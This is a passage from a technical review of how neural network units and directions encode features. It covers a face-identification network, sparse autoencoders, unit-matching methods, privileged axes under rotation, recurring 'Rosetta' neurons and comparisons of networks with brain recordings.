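The mistake could affect comparisons between models and brains. Researchers often compare how well a model predicts one person's brain activity with how well other people's brain activity predicts it. They treat the second figure as a noise ceiling, the best score any model could be expected to reach. But in the RSA comparisons of small networks, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled a network trained on several easy ones. By that standard, the network trained on easy tasks would exceed the ceiling, although it cannot do any of the hard tasks. Some of the differences between brains that researchers treat as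 noise may likewise come from computations that both brains perform in different ways.

A different similarity measure may help, but only if the analyst knows what to look for. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares systems only along the dimensions that carry information about the task, and reports that correlations unrelated to the task can overwhelm the relevant ones in RSA. Weighting all dimensions equally would not solve the problem, because the outputs for the easy feature and parity depend on at most two of the last hidden layer's 64 dimensions.

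Causal tests have a related weakness, because analysts usually choose which directions to test by looking for strong signals. A steering experiment can confirm that a direction matters, but it will not reveal one that nobody tested. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of what the system does. In their network, an analyst who knew that it reported parity would notice that steering along the top components never changed the parity answers, and would know to test other directions.

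## A face network read by unit and by ensemble

Lampinen and colleagues chose both features and trained their small networks to report them. A face-recognition network is trained only to identify the person in a photograph, but its activity also contains other information, such as the person's gender and the angle of the head. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied one such network unit by unit and through the principal components of a whole layer. The journal version, Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, reports the same results for a second network with a different architecture.

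### The network and the photographs

The main network has 101 layers and learned from about 5.7 million images to tell 58,020 people apart. After training, the researchers removed its output layer and kept the layer before it, whose 512 units represent a face. To judge whether two photographs show the same person, they computed the cosine similarity between the activity patterns the photographs produced in these units.

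The test set contains 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people. (The preprint gives 22,248 in its methods but 22,357 in its results.) The network processed each photograph and its mirror image, and the researchers averaged the two activity patterns. This common practice cancels any activity that would distinguish a head turned left from one turned right, so "viewpoint" here means only how far the head is turned away from the camera.

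### What single units encode

For each unit, Parde and colleagues calculated the share of variance that each feature explains. They treated each person as a separate class for identity and divided viewpoint into five ranges of angle. The last column of the table shows the share each feature would explain on average if the unit's responses were random numbers. This share equals the number of classes minus one, divided by the number of images minus one.

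| Feature | Average share of a unit's variance | Highest share in any unit | Units with a significant effect | Share expected for random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | 76.1% | 100% | 15.9% |
| Gender | 0.45% | 4.1% | 71.5% | 0.004% |
| Viewpoint | 0.20% | 1.8% | 54.7% | 0.02% |

Identity explains at least 65.7% of the variance in every unit's responses, so no unit specialises in gender or viewpoint. When gender explains 0.45% of a unit's variance, its average responses to men and women differ by only about 0.14 standard deviations.

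The percentages of significant units are high mostly because there are so many images. With 22,248 images, gender is significant for a unit if it explains just 0.07% of the unit's variance, and viewpoint if it explains 0.11%. Most of the layer therefore appears to encode gender when judged by the number of significant units, but hardly any of it does when judged by the share of variance explained.

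### Combining units

Parde and colleagues tested how many units are needed for identification by drawing random subsets of units, 50 for each size, and comparing about 31 million pairs of photographs. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a pair showing the same person is more similar than a pair showing different people. The AUC was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. Accuracy hardly depended on which units they drew. The units' responses were nearly uncorrelated, with 95% of the correlations between −0.17 and 0.17, so different units provide different information about identity.

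An AUC of 0.95 is impressive for 3% of the units but would not be enough to find a person in a large collection. In a search through 5,562 photographs, the size of the sets that Parde and colleagues compared, an average of about 280 photographs of other people would rank above a correct match.

Gender and viewpoint require a trained readout. With all 512 units, a linear classifier tested on people it wasn't trained on identified gender correctly for 91.1% of photographs, compared with 57% for always guessing "male". A linear regression predicted viewpoint to within 7.35°. Gender accuracy fell gradually as the researchers removed units, while viewpoint predictions were no better than chance with 32 units. Parde and colleagues warn against comparing the three accuracy measures because their scales differ.

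The weak effects in single units are enough to explain the high accuracy for gender. If we scale all units to the same variance, the squared distance between the average patterns for men and women is the sum of 512 contributions of about 0.018 each, or 9.4, so the distance $d$ is 3.07. If the units were also independent and Gaussian, the earlier formula $\Phi(d/2)$ would give an accuracy of 94%, close to the measured 91.1%. The same calculation with 16 units gives 61%.

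Gender would still have almost no effect on RSA. On the same scale, the average squared distance between two photographs of different people is about 1,024, and a difference in gender adds only 9.4, or about 1%. Gender resembles the earlier feature with 1% of the variance, which a probe could also decode well.

### The same layer along its principal components

The principal components of the layer form another set of 512 perpendicular axes, so switching to them rotates the space without changing any distances. Parde and colleagues calculated the share of each component's variance that each feature explains. Identity's share was largest in the first components. Gender's share peaked in components 2 to 10 and again in roughly 164 to 202, and viewpoint's peaked around 220 to 230. Readouts limited to 30 neighbouring components predicted each feature best in the ranges where its share was largest.

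The researchers then measured how closely each unit's axis aligned with each component. The axes of all 512 units aligned about equally with the components for all three features, whereas the axis of a unit tuned to viewpoint would lie close to the viewpoint components.

The two readings give the same ranking, with identity first, gender second and viewpoint third, but different answers on whether the layer separates the features. The layer resembles the earlier example with units $(3a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(3a-b)/\sqrt2$, where the principal components recover $a$ and $b$ exactly. They do so only because $a$ has more variance than $b$. If the variances were equal, any pair of perpendicular axes would be equally valid principal components.

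Identity, gender and viewpoint are also less cleanly separated in the face network than one of the analyses suggests. Parde and colleagues compared the components with a direction for each feature, and found identity mainly in the first 150 components, gender in components 150 to 200 and viewpoint beyond 200. For identity, they used the average pattern for each person, but for gender and viewpoint they used the weights of trained readouts. When components are equally informative, such readouts give more weight to those with less variance. For example, if gender explains 1% of the variance in two components with variances of 100 and 1, the readout's weight on the second is ten times as large. This shifts the gender and viewpoint directions towards late components, which have less variance. The variance shares aren't affected by this weighting, and they place some of the gender information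 among the first ten components.

### Testing the ranking

The agreement between units and components does not independently support the ranking. A rotation leaves a feature's share of the layer's variance unchanged, so the weighted average of its shares must be the same over the units, the components and any other set of perpendicular axes.

Identity also had to rank above gender. Each person in the dataset has one gender label, so any difference between the averages for men and women is also a difference between people. Identity therefore explains at least as much variance as gender in any unit of any network. In a unit that responded only to gender, each would explain 100% of the variance.

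The large number of people inflates identity's share further. With 3,531 classes and only about six photographs per person, identity would explain 16% of the variance of random numbers. The standard correction for this lowers the average share from 69% to

$$1-(1-0.691)\times\frac{22{,}247}{18{,}717}=63\%.$$

It is more informative to compare gender with an arbitrary division of the same people into two groups. If everyone had the same number of photographs, such a division would explain on average 1/3,530 of the variance between people, or about 0.02% of a unit's total variance. Gender explains 23 times as much, so the layer encodes it, though weakly.

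This comparison also gives a better baseline for the number of significant units. Parde and colleagues say that 5% of units would show a gender effect by chance. Their threshold is already corrected for 512 tests, so only 0.01% of units would pass it by chance if all the photographs were independent. But photographs of the same person produce similar activity, so roughly 6% of units would pass if people were divided arbitrarily. The observed 71.5% is well above all these figures.

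Identity's lead over viewpoint is informative because the same person can appear at many angles, so a network that responded mainly to head angle would have produced the opposite ranking. The order of gender and viewpoint is less certain. Their average shares differ by only a factor of about two, and viewpoint's share depends on how much the angle varies in the test photographs and on the averaging of mirror images.

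Parde and colleagues say that the network prioritises identity over gender and gender over viewpoint. Their evidence comes from variance and decoding, which don't show whether the network causally uses this information. The network was trained only to tell people apart and may use gender to do so, but they did not test this by intervening on the gender direction.

### Why this layer has no preferred axes

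The layer's design explains why its units mix the features. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) describes a training method that rescales the layer's activity $f$ to a fixed length, after which the output layer calculates a score $W_j^{\top}f+b_j$ for each person $j$. As with the residual stream, rotating $f$ and every $W_j$ together leaves all the scores unchanged. It also preserves the cosine similarities that the system uses after training.

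Parde and colleagues write that "any orthogonal basis is as good as any other". That is true of this layer, so there was little reason to expect tuned units in it. But the choice of basis matters in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, as in the earlier example of setting negative activity to zero.

They extend their argument to the face-responsive areas of the primate brain. They suggest that a physiologist who recorded from units like these would call them identity-tuned and might conclude that the brain had discarded viewpoint. This is a good warning, because weak signals spread over many neurons are just as easy to miss in a brain. But the claim that the axes are arbitrary applies less well to neurons. Their firing rates cannot be negative, and Dorrell and colleagues proved that this constraint can rule out all other tunings. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies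 semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* also cites earlier recordings in which each neuron seemed to encode a separate axis of variation among faces.

### Asking people to interpret units and directions

Even where units have a special role in the computation, other directions may be easier for people to interpret. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this on 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet-50 image classifier. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to express the layer's activity for these images as sums of ten directions. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most images.

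Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be correct half the time. Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the practice and attention checks.

| Experiment | Correct for units | Correct for directions |
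|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Natural images, with similar categories in both groups | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Natural and synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The directions did significantly better in all three experiments, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. The second experiment matched the categories of the images to prevent a shortcut. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, for example, a participant can reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. The advantage remained after matching, though Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the matching was only partly successful.

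The researchers also caution that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, not whether people understand what the images have in common. The comparison somewhat favours directions, because they chose the most prominent of ten directions fitted to each unit's top images but had no such choice for the unit.

These directions also depend on the unit axes. Non-negative factorisation requires non-negative activity and builds each direction by adding units with non-negative weights. A random rotation of the layer would generally create negative activity, so the method would no longer work. The experiment therefore suggests that combinations of units can be easier to interpret than single units, but not that any set of axes would work.

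Colin and colleagues also compared the causal importance of units and directions by setting each to zero for the images that activated it most. Removing a direction lowered the network's output score more than removing a unit did in all but the first of the network's four blocks. This may be partly because a direction combines several units, so removing it can take away more activity.

A much larger gap appears in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activity as a usually longer list of rarely active components. The paper scores a unit or component by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. In CLIP, a model that links images and text, the best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best autoencoder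 components scored between 0.57 and 1.00. In a test, 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept, and their choices matched the score in 79% of cases.

Most of the original units in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes, so their low scores are weak evidence about units elsewhere in the network. The score also measures activity from each unit's minimum. A unit that is moderately active for most images therefore scores close to the average similarity of the whole image set, even if the images that activate it most strongly share a concept. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, this score did not correlate with a measure of how well a language model could predict a component's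 activity from a verbal description.

### The case for units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared two sets of units from the same blocks of Llama 3.1 8B. The first set is the hidden units inside each block, taken immediately after the nonlinear step. The second is the block's outputs, which are weighted sums of those hidden units and enter the residual stream without another nonlinear step.

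The model had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" to match the subject of a sentence. Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average activity. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Reproducing the preference took about 100 times as many output units as hidden units. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 hidden units reproduced it almost perfectly, which is roughly the number of sparse autoencoder components needed.

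Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear function acting on each hidden unit explains the difference. The face layer has no such function, so it is more like the block's outputs. This would explain why single units are a good choice for the hidden layer but a poor one for the face layer. Using the original units also avoids an autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

Single units can matter in face networks too. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) found units selective for particular identities in a face-recognition network. These units also distinguished faces the researchers had not used to select them, and manipulating the network showed that they were important for recognition. But every unit in the layer Parde and colleagues studied distinguished identities, and rotated axes probably would too. To show that a layer's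 unit axes are special, researchers need to compare them with random directions, as Zhou and colleagues did in their ablations.

### Category selectivity and general object features

Some units and brain regions respond strongly to one category, such as faces. A related debate is whether they are specialised for that category or respond to more general features that its members share.

van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, examined this with fMRI recordings of three people viewing images from hundreds of object categories. They combined the participants' responses into a common set of features, so their analysis concerns directions in brain activity rather than single voxels. They then scored each category by how strongly it engaged selective features. Faces, bodies and scenes scored highly, as expected, but the analysis also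 revealed selectivity for categories not previously known to have it.

Next, they tried to predict these scores from general object properties derived from people's behaviour. A few properties, mostly related to meaning, accounted for selectivity in the brain, while image-processing networks required more properties, most of them visual. The ranking of categories by selectivity also matched only moderately between brains and networks. The results support the view that category selectivity follows from general object features, but they are correlations from three people and do not show that the features cause the selective responses. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) also reports consistent differences between selectivity in networks and in the human brain.

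Training can produce category selectivity without any category labels. The Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* describes networks that learn only to distinguish each image from every other. In doing so, they learn visual features that also separate faces from bodies and words from objects. A face-selective unit in such a network is therefore not evidence that the network was trained to treat faces as a category, although it may still use the unit to recognise them.

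## Comparing two networks unit by unit and by geometry

A unit's clear tuning in a trained network might result from the network's random starting weights. If a second network, trained from different starting weights, develops a unit that responds to the same stimuli, chance becomes a less likely explanation. Finding such units requires pairing the units of the two networks, and the result depends on which differences between the networks the pairing is allowed to ignore.

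### What each method ignores

Suppose both networks see the same stimuli, and tables $X$ and $Y$ contain their activity with each unit's mean subtracted. Unit 7 in one network has no reason to correspond to unit 7 in the other, so the analyst looks for a matrix $M$ that brings $XM$ as close as possible to $Y$. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared three methods that allow different matrices:

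| Method | Matrices allowed | Differences ignored |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | permutations | the order of the units |
| Procrustes | rotations and reflections | the choice of axes |
| Linear regression | any matrix | the choice of axes, and any stretching or shearing |

Every permutation is a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is a linear map, so the smallest achievable distance between the two tables stays the same or shrinks from one row to the next. RSA with Euclidean distances and CKA don't fit a matrix, but like Procrustes, they give the same result when either table is rotated.

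The two-unit layers from earlier show how much scores from different methods can differ. One layer has units $3a$ and $b$, and the other has units $(3a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(3a-b)/\sqrt2$. A rotation and a sign change turn one layer into the other, so Procrustes, regression, RSA and CKA all give a perfect score. The best one-to-one matching pairs $3a$ with $(3a-b)/\sqrt2$, at a correlation of 0.95, and $b$ with $(3a+b)/\sqrt2$, at 0.32. The average correlation is 0.63, but $b$ has no close counterpart, since it shares only 10% of its variance with its partner.

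Unit-by-unit matches are even weaker after random rotations of larger layers. If a layer has $p$ uncorrelated units of equal variance, the correlations between the original and rotated units are the entries of the rotation matrix, which are typically about $1/\sqrt p$ in size. With 512 units, the best match for a given unit has a correlation of only about 0.13.

Matching units can also give a higher score than comparing geometry. For example, if one layer has units $a$ and $3b$ and another has $3a$ and $b$, each unit has an exact counterpart in the other layer when agreement is measured by correlation, which ignores a unit's scale. But feature $a$ has 10% of the variance in the first layer and 90% in the second, so the layers' geometries differ greatly. In this table, the fitted scores are the average correlation between units after the best fit, and the RSA and CKA scores assume a large,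 balanced stimulus set.

| Score | $3a$, $b$ against the mixed units | $3a$, $b$ against $a$, $3b$ |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 0.63 | 1 |
| Procrustes | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 1 |
| RSA and CKA | 1 | 0.22 |

Two networks can therefore agree unit by unit and still give different answers about which feature has the most variance.

### Soft matching

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size, which rules out most comparisons between different architectures. Semi-matching avoids this by pairing each unit with its most similar unit in the other network and letting several units share a partner. But a layer with many units then scores as similar to almost any other layer. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two networks of three units each, whose tuning curves have nothing in common, and a third network that contains copies of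 all six units. Semi-matching from either small network to the large one gives a perfect score of 1, although the small networks score 0 with each other.

Khosla and Williams instead give every unit a limited amount of weight to distribute. For networks with $N_x$ and $N_y$ units, their score is

$$s(X,Y)=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns of the two activity tables, and the entries of $P$ must satisfy

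$$P_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac1{N_x},\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac1{N_y}.$$

They compare this to shipping goods between warehouses. Each unit of the first network has $1/N_x$ of the goods to send, each unit of the second has room for $1/N_y$, and the best plan sends as much as possible between units with similar tuning. In the example, each unit of a small network has a third to send, but its copy in the large network has room for only a sixth. The other sixth must go to an unrelated unit, so the score is 0.5.

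When the networks have the same number of units, the best plan normally matches each unit with exactly one unit in the other network, and the score is the average correlation across these pairs. Linear programming finds the best plan efficiently, without trying every possible matching. If we replace the correlations with squared distances, minimise instead of maximise, and take the square root of the result, we get a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality means that if two networks are both close to a third, they can't be far from each other.

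### Language models with similar geometry but different units

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared every layer of several ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet variants with every other layer, using the same English text. A unit-level score based on semi-matching was high between layers of one model but low between models of different families. CKA, which compares geometry, gave considerable similarity even across families. The highest scores between models came from regression, which predicted each unit from all the units of another model's layer. A unit in BERT may therefore have no counterpart in GPT-2 and still be close to a weighted sum of GPT-2's units.

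The families differed in training data as well as design. Training can't explain the whole pattern, though, because even models with random weights had more similar geometry within a family than between families.

The high unit-level scores within a model partly reflect the transformer's residual stream, which carries each coordinate from one block to the next. A unit in one layer is therefore partly a copy of the unit in the same position one layer earlier. The low scores between models could mean either that every model has arbitrary axes or that the models share some axes, but not enough to produce a high average. Deciding between these explanations requires a baseline score for arbitrary axes.

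### Rotating one network as a baseline

Khosla and Williams obtain the baseline by rotating one of the two networks. If the axes are arbitrary, the matching score should be the same before and after a random rotation $Q$. They also apply partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha=0$ leaves the axes unchanged and $\alpha=1$ is the full rotation. All these rotations preserve the distances between stimuli, so any change in the score must come from the axes.

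Three comparisons used pairs of image classifiers that differed in their random starting weights, their architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or their training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). In all three, and in both early and late layers, the soft-matching score was highest for the original axes and fell steadily as those axes were rotated further.

Kapoor and colleagues ran a similar test on larger ImageNet classifiers, comparing two copies of each architecture trained from different starting weights. The table gives the lowest and highest one-to-one matching scores among the convolutional layers.

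| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation almost always lowered the score, though in one ResNet50 layer the difference was under 3%. The lowest rotated scores are close to the 0.13 calculated earlier for 512 uncorrelated units, but the highest are far above it, probably because a few directions account for much of the variance in some layers. Most weighted sums of units then mainly reflect those directions, so they resemble each other, like the two mixed units in the earlier example. A matching score of 0.7 can therefore come mostly from shared geometry, and only the drop after rotation is evidence about the axes.

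Kapoor and colleagues also found that regression aligned the networks only slightly better than Procrustes, so the networks differed mainly by a rotation. Alignment was strongest in the early layers. Nearly all of the alignment appeared during the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levelled off. This suggests that the networks' similarity comes more from shared architecture and similar inputs than from reaching the same final solution.

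Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the question to recordings from several brain systems. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. They also report that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring needed to connect to later stages, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The reduction in active neurons fits the low total activity that Bordelon and Pehlevan found in mouse neurons.

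### Why unit-wise nonlinearities break the symmetry

In a network without nonlinear steps, the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of a layer's activity, so the rotation need not change the network's output. Rectification, which sets negative activity to zero, removes almost all of this freedom to rotate.

Suppose that rotating by $Q$ and then rectifying always gives the same result as rectifying and then rotating. A pattern that is −1 in one unit and 0 in all others rectifies to zero, and rotating zero gives zero. Rotating the pattern first gives minus one column of $Q$, which must also rectify to zero, so that column has no negative entries. The same holds for every column. Because the columns are also at right angles to each other, no two can be positive in the same place. There are as many columns as units, and each has length 1, so each column contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere,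 which means that $Q$ only reorders the units.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether later layers can learn to work with rotated activity, using a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They rotated the first layer's activity just before its nonlinear step, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same for each following layer in turn. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights, and the increase was larger for later layers.

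*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) replaced the nonlinear function with functions that single out directions other than the unit axes. After training, the activity clustered only around those directions. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between already trained networks, because the experimenter chose the directions in advance.

Unit-wise nonlinearities make some axes more useful than others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines a privileged basis as one that gives features an incentive to align with its axes, but notes that they often don't. Separate networks could also end up with different axes that work equally well. *Contravariance Theory* gives a reason to expect networks to agree, since it derives privileged axes from the constraints that the task imposes. Robinson (2025) puts more weight on training and concludes that a network's architecture does not strictly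 determine whether it develops specialised units like those in the brain.

Brown and colleagues found little agreement between the units of different networks. They compared pairs of ResNets, up to 32 times the normal width, by reordering the units of one network to match the other's as closely as possible. The match hardly improved with width, and in all but the narrowest networks, untrained pairs matched better than trained pairs. They conclude that a network needs suitable axes but that no single set is the right one.

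The results from rotated networks don't contradict this conclusion, because an imperfect match can still be better than the match after rotation. But the studies' results for untrained networks do conflict, since Kapoor and colleagues found lower matching scores before training than after. The studies used different networks and sampled each layer differently, and it is unclear which difference is responsible.

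Brown and colleagues also trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, and kept those blocks frozen while training the rest of the second network from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to make the units of later layers match much better, both in a convolutional network and in an image transformer. Some of the disagreement between axes in later layers may therefore start in the earliest layers.

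### Axes in the residual stream

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that training leaves a slight preference for particular axes in a language model's residual stream, although the model's basic design favours none. They studied 12 models from six families, including three Mamba models, which are not transformers. They used semi-matching and scored each match on stimuli not used to find it. They excluded each text's first token because its huge activity had inflated the results.

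For 627 sentences, the average correlation between the units of one Pythia model and their partners in the other models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small, but it occurred for every model. Rotation also weakened the match between the models' axes and human brain responses, which were recorded with fMRI in two experiments while people read the same sentences. The average correlation with single voxels fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. These correlations were tiny even before rotation, since a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to about half a percent of a voxel's variance.

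In another test, de Varda and colleagues replaced the second network with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The best-matching unit again did better on average than the best-matching rotated unit, by 0.018 to 0.054 depending on the type of feature. They also fitted probes for these features and found that the weight was more concentrated in a few units on the original axes than after any of the random rotations. A readout that can use only a few units would therefore perform worse after rotation, whereas an ordinary probe would not.

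They then searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it beat the original axes for all 12 models and every target, usually by a wide margin. This is not surprising for the linguistic features, because a rotation can place one axis along the direction that a probe would use for each feature, and a layer with hundreds of units has ample room to do this for all 16 feature tasks at once. The wide margin confirms that most features don't lie along single units, but it doesn't show that the optimal axes have any role in the model.

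The preference for particular axes grew during training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) and 0.014 at the end. Most of the growth came late in training, unlike the early convergence in image classifiers. One possible cause is Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, which scales each weight's updates separately and so treats the coordinates differently from other directions. Another is that some residual coordinates receive most of their input from a few hidden units inside the blocks and take on those units' tuning.

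### Units that recur across models

Average matching scores don't show whether all units match moderately well or a few match closely while the rest have no counterpart. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counts individual matches instead. It compares only the hidden units inside transformer blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit, and calls the matched ones Rosetta neurons.

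The researchers run two models on the same data, about 10 million tokens of text or 50,000 images, and correlate every unit in one with every unit in the other. Unit $u$ in model A and unit $v$ in model B match only if $v$ is the unit in model B most correlated with $u$, and $u$ is the unit in model A most correlated with $v$. Repeating this for pairs of larger and larger models shows how the number of matches grows. The language models come from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and have roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For vision, the researchers pair image-generating models with models trained to recognise or describe images.

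The number of recurring units closely follows a power law,

$$R=c\,N^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the average number of units in the two models and the exponent $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to 40% of what it was. The language models range from about 40,000 to 2 million units. Over that range, the same exponent gives ten times as many recurring units and about a fifth of the original share.

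The rule sets no minimum correlation, so the counts need a control. If the correlations between two models with $N$ units each were independent random numbers, each would have a 1 in $2N-1$ chance of being the largest in both its row and its column. With $N^2$ correlations, about half the units would find a partner by chance. Real correlations are not independent, because many units can have the same closest unit in the other model. Dravid and colleagues applied the rule to untrained networks and found very few matches and no consistent growth with size. The growth also disappeared in trained models when they broke the correspondence between the two models' inputs. Training therefore produces the trend, although the rule may still affect the numbers. For example, if both models have several near-copies of a unit, the rule may match only one copy from each, so more redundancy in larger models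 could account for some of the falling share.

### A capacity model of recurring units

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law by assuming that a network has more features to encode than units. The network can give a feature nearly a whole unit or mix it with other features in the same unit. A unit devoted to one feature should look the same in any network that learns the feature, while mixtures are likely to differ between networks.

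In their model, the feature of rank $r$ has importance $w_r\propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Its isolation $s_r$ measures how much of the signal in its best unit comes from that feature rather than from the others mixed into the unit. The network chooses the isolations to maximise

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N .$$

The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than polishing one that is already clean. The constraint gives the network a total budget proportional to its number of units, with $\kappa$ a constant. At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is constant across those features. This gives

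$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. Adding up the isolations shows that they use a budget that grows as $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The number of features isolated enough to recur across networks grows at the same rate.

An exponent of 0.6 requires a $\beta$ of about 1.7. But $\beta$ isn't measured independently, and any value above 1 gives an exponent below 1, so the model accounts for the slower-than-proportional growth without predicting the exponent. Its more testable prediction is that the average isolation of recurring features should grow as $N^{1-1/\beta}$, or about 2.5 times for every tenfold increase in units at this value of $\beta$, while the average for the rest should shrink towards zero.

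The measurements match the direction of this prediction. In Pythia, Dravid and colleagues compared each unit's outgoing weights with the directions for all the tokens in the vocabulary. In larger models, the recurring units were increasingly aligned with a small set of tokens, but other units showed almost no such alignment at any size. For OpenCLIP, a family of models that link images and text, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each unit most and asked whether the unit responded to one coherent thing. The share of units judged coherent rose with model size for recurring units and fell for others. Both measures are indirect, and neither tests whether the model depends on the units.

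The recurring units in larger Pythia models also respond more often to specialised text, especially code and mathematics. The researchers used the activity of one such unit, which responds to JavaScript, to select 16 million tokens from a collection of code in several languages. The selection overlapped almost perfectly with the real JavaScript files (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). A JavaScript-responsive unit that does not recur scored only 0.09, slightly above the 0.06 for random selection. This comparison covers a single chosen pair of units, but it shows how selective a recurring unit can be.

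These results concern the first meaning of "prioritises", the number of units devoted to a feature. Dravid and colleagues point out that models may also share computations carried by directions or groups of units, which a search for matching pairs would miss. A falling share of recurring units therefore doesn't mean that larger models have less in common.

### Matching units to the brain

Most comparisons between networks and brains use regression, which can model the response of a neuron or voxel as any mixture of a network's units. *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* examines selectivity for faces and scenes and shows that, because of this flexibility, standard regressions could not distinguish networks whose tuning aligned with the brain's from networks whose tuning did not.

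Khosla and Williams found a similar problem in fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs from four people. They compared three pathways of the visual cortex with four image classifiers, two convolutional and two containing transformers. Regression gave a similar ranking for every combination of network and pathway. With soft matching, the convolutional networks fitted the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than the transformers did. All four classifiers also fitted this pathway better than the other two pathways. That agrees with what neuroscientists believe about the pathways. But each voxel averages the activity of many neurons, so matching a unit to a voxel doesn't show that the unit matches a single neuron.

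*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) also reports that regression and RSA show high alignment between networks and every visual pathway. It proposes a score that depends on the axes, but the score compares sparse components of the activity rather than the recorded units.

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins et al., 2021) compared single units in a network with single neurons in face-responsive areas of the macaque brain. The network was a β-VAE, which learns to compress an image into the values of a few units and reconstruct the image from them. A penalty during training encourages those units to vary independently, and some come to follow properties such as a face's age or gender. Single units in the β-VAE matched single neurons more closely than did units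 in the alternative models, which included networks trained to classify faces.

The β-VAE's penalty applies to each unit separately, so rotating the units would change the penalty. The model is therefore designed to favor particular axes, unlike the face-identification layer that Parde and colleagues studied. A poor match between neurons and a classifier's units may only mean that the analyst chose a layer with arbitrary axes. The good match with the β-VAE is more informative, because an arbitrary rotation of either the model's units or the neurons' responses would probably have removed it.

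### Which scores separate families of models

Without a known answer, it is hard to tell which similarity score is best. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used a practical test. They took 35 vision models trained on ImageNet, grouped them into families by architecture and type of training, and checked whether each score rated models from the same family as more similar than models from different families. They measured the separation by

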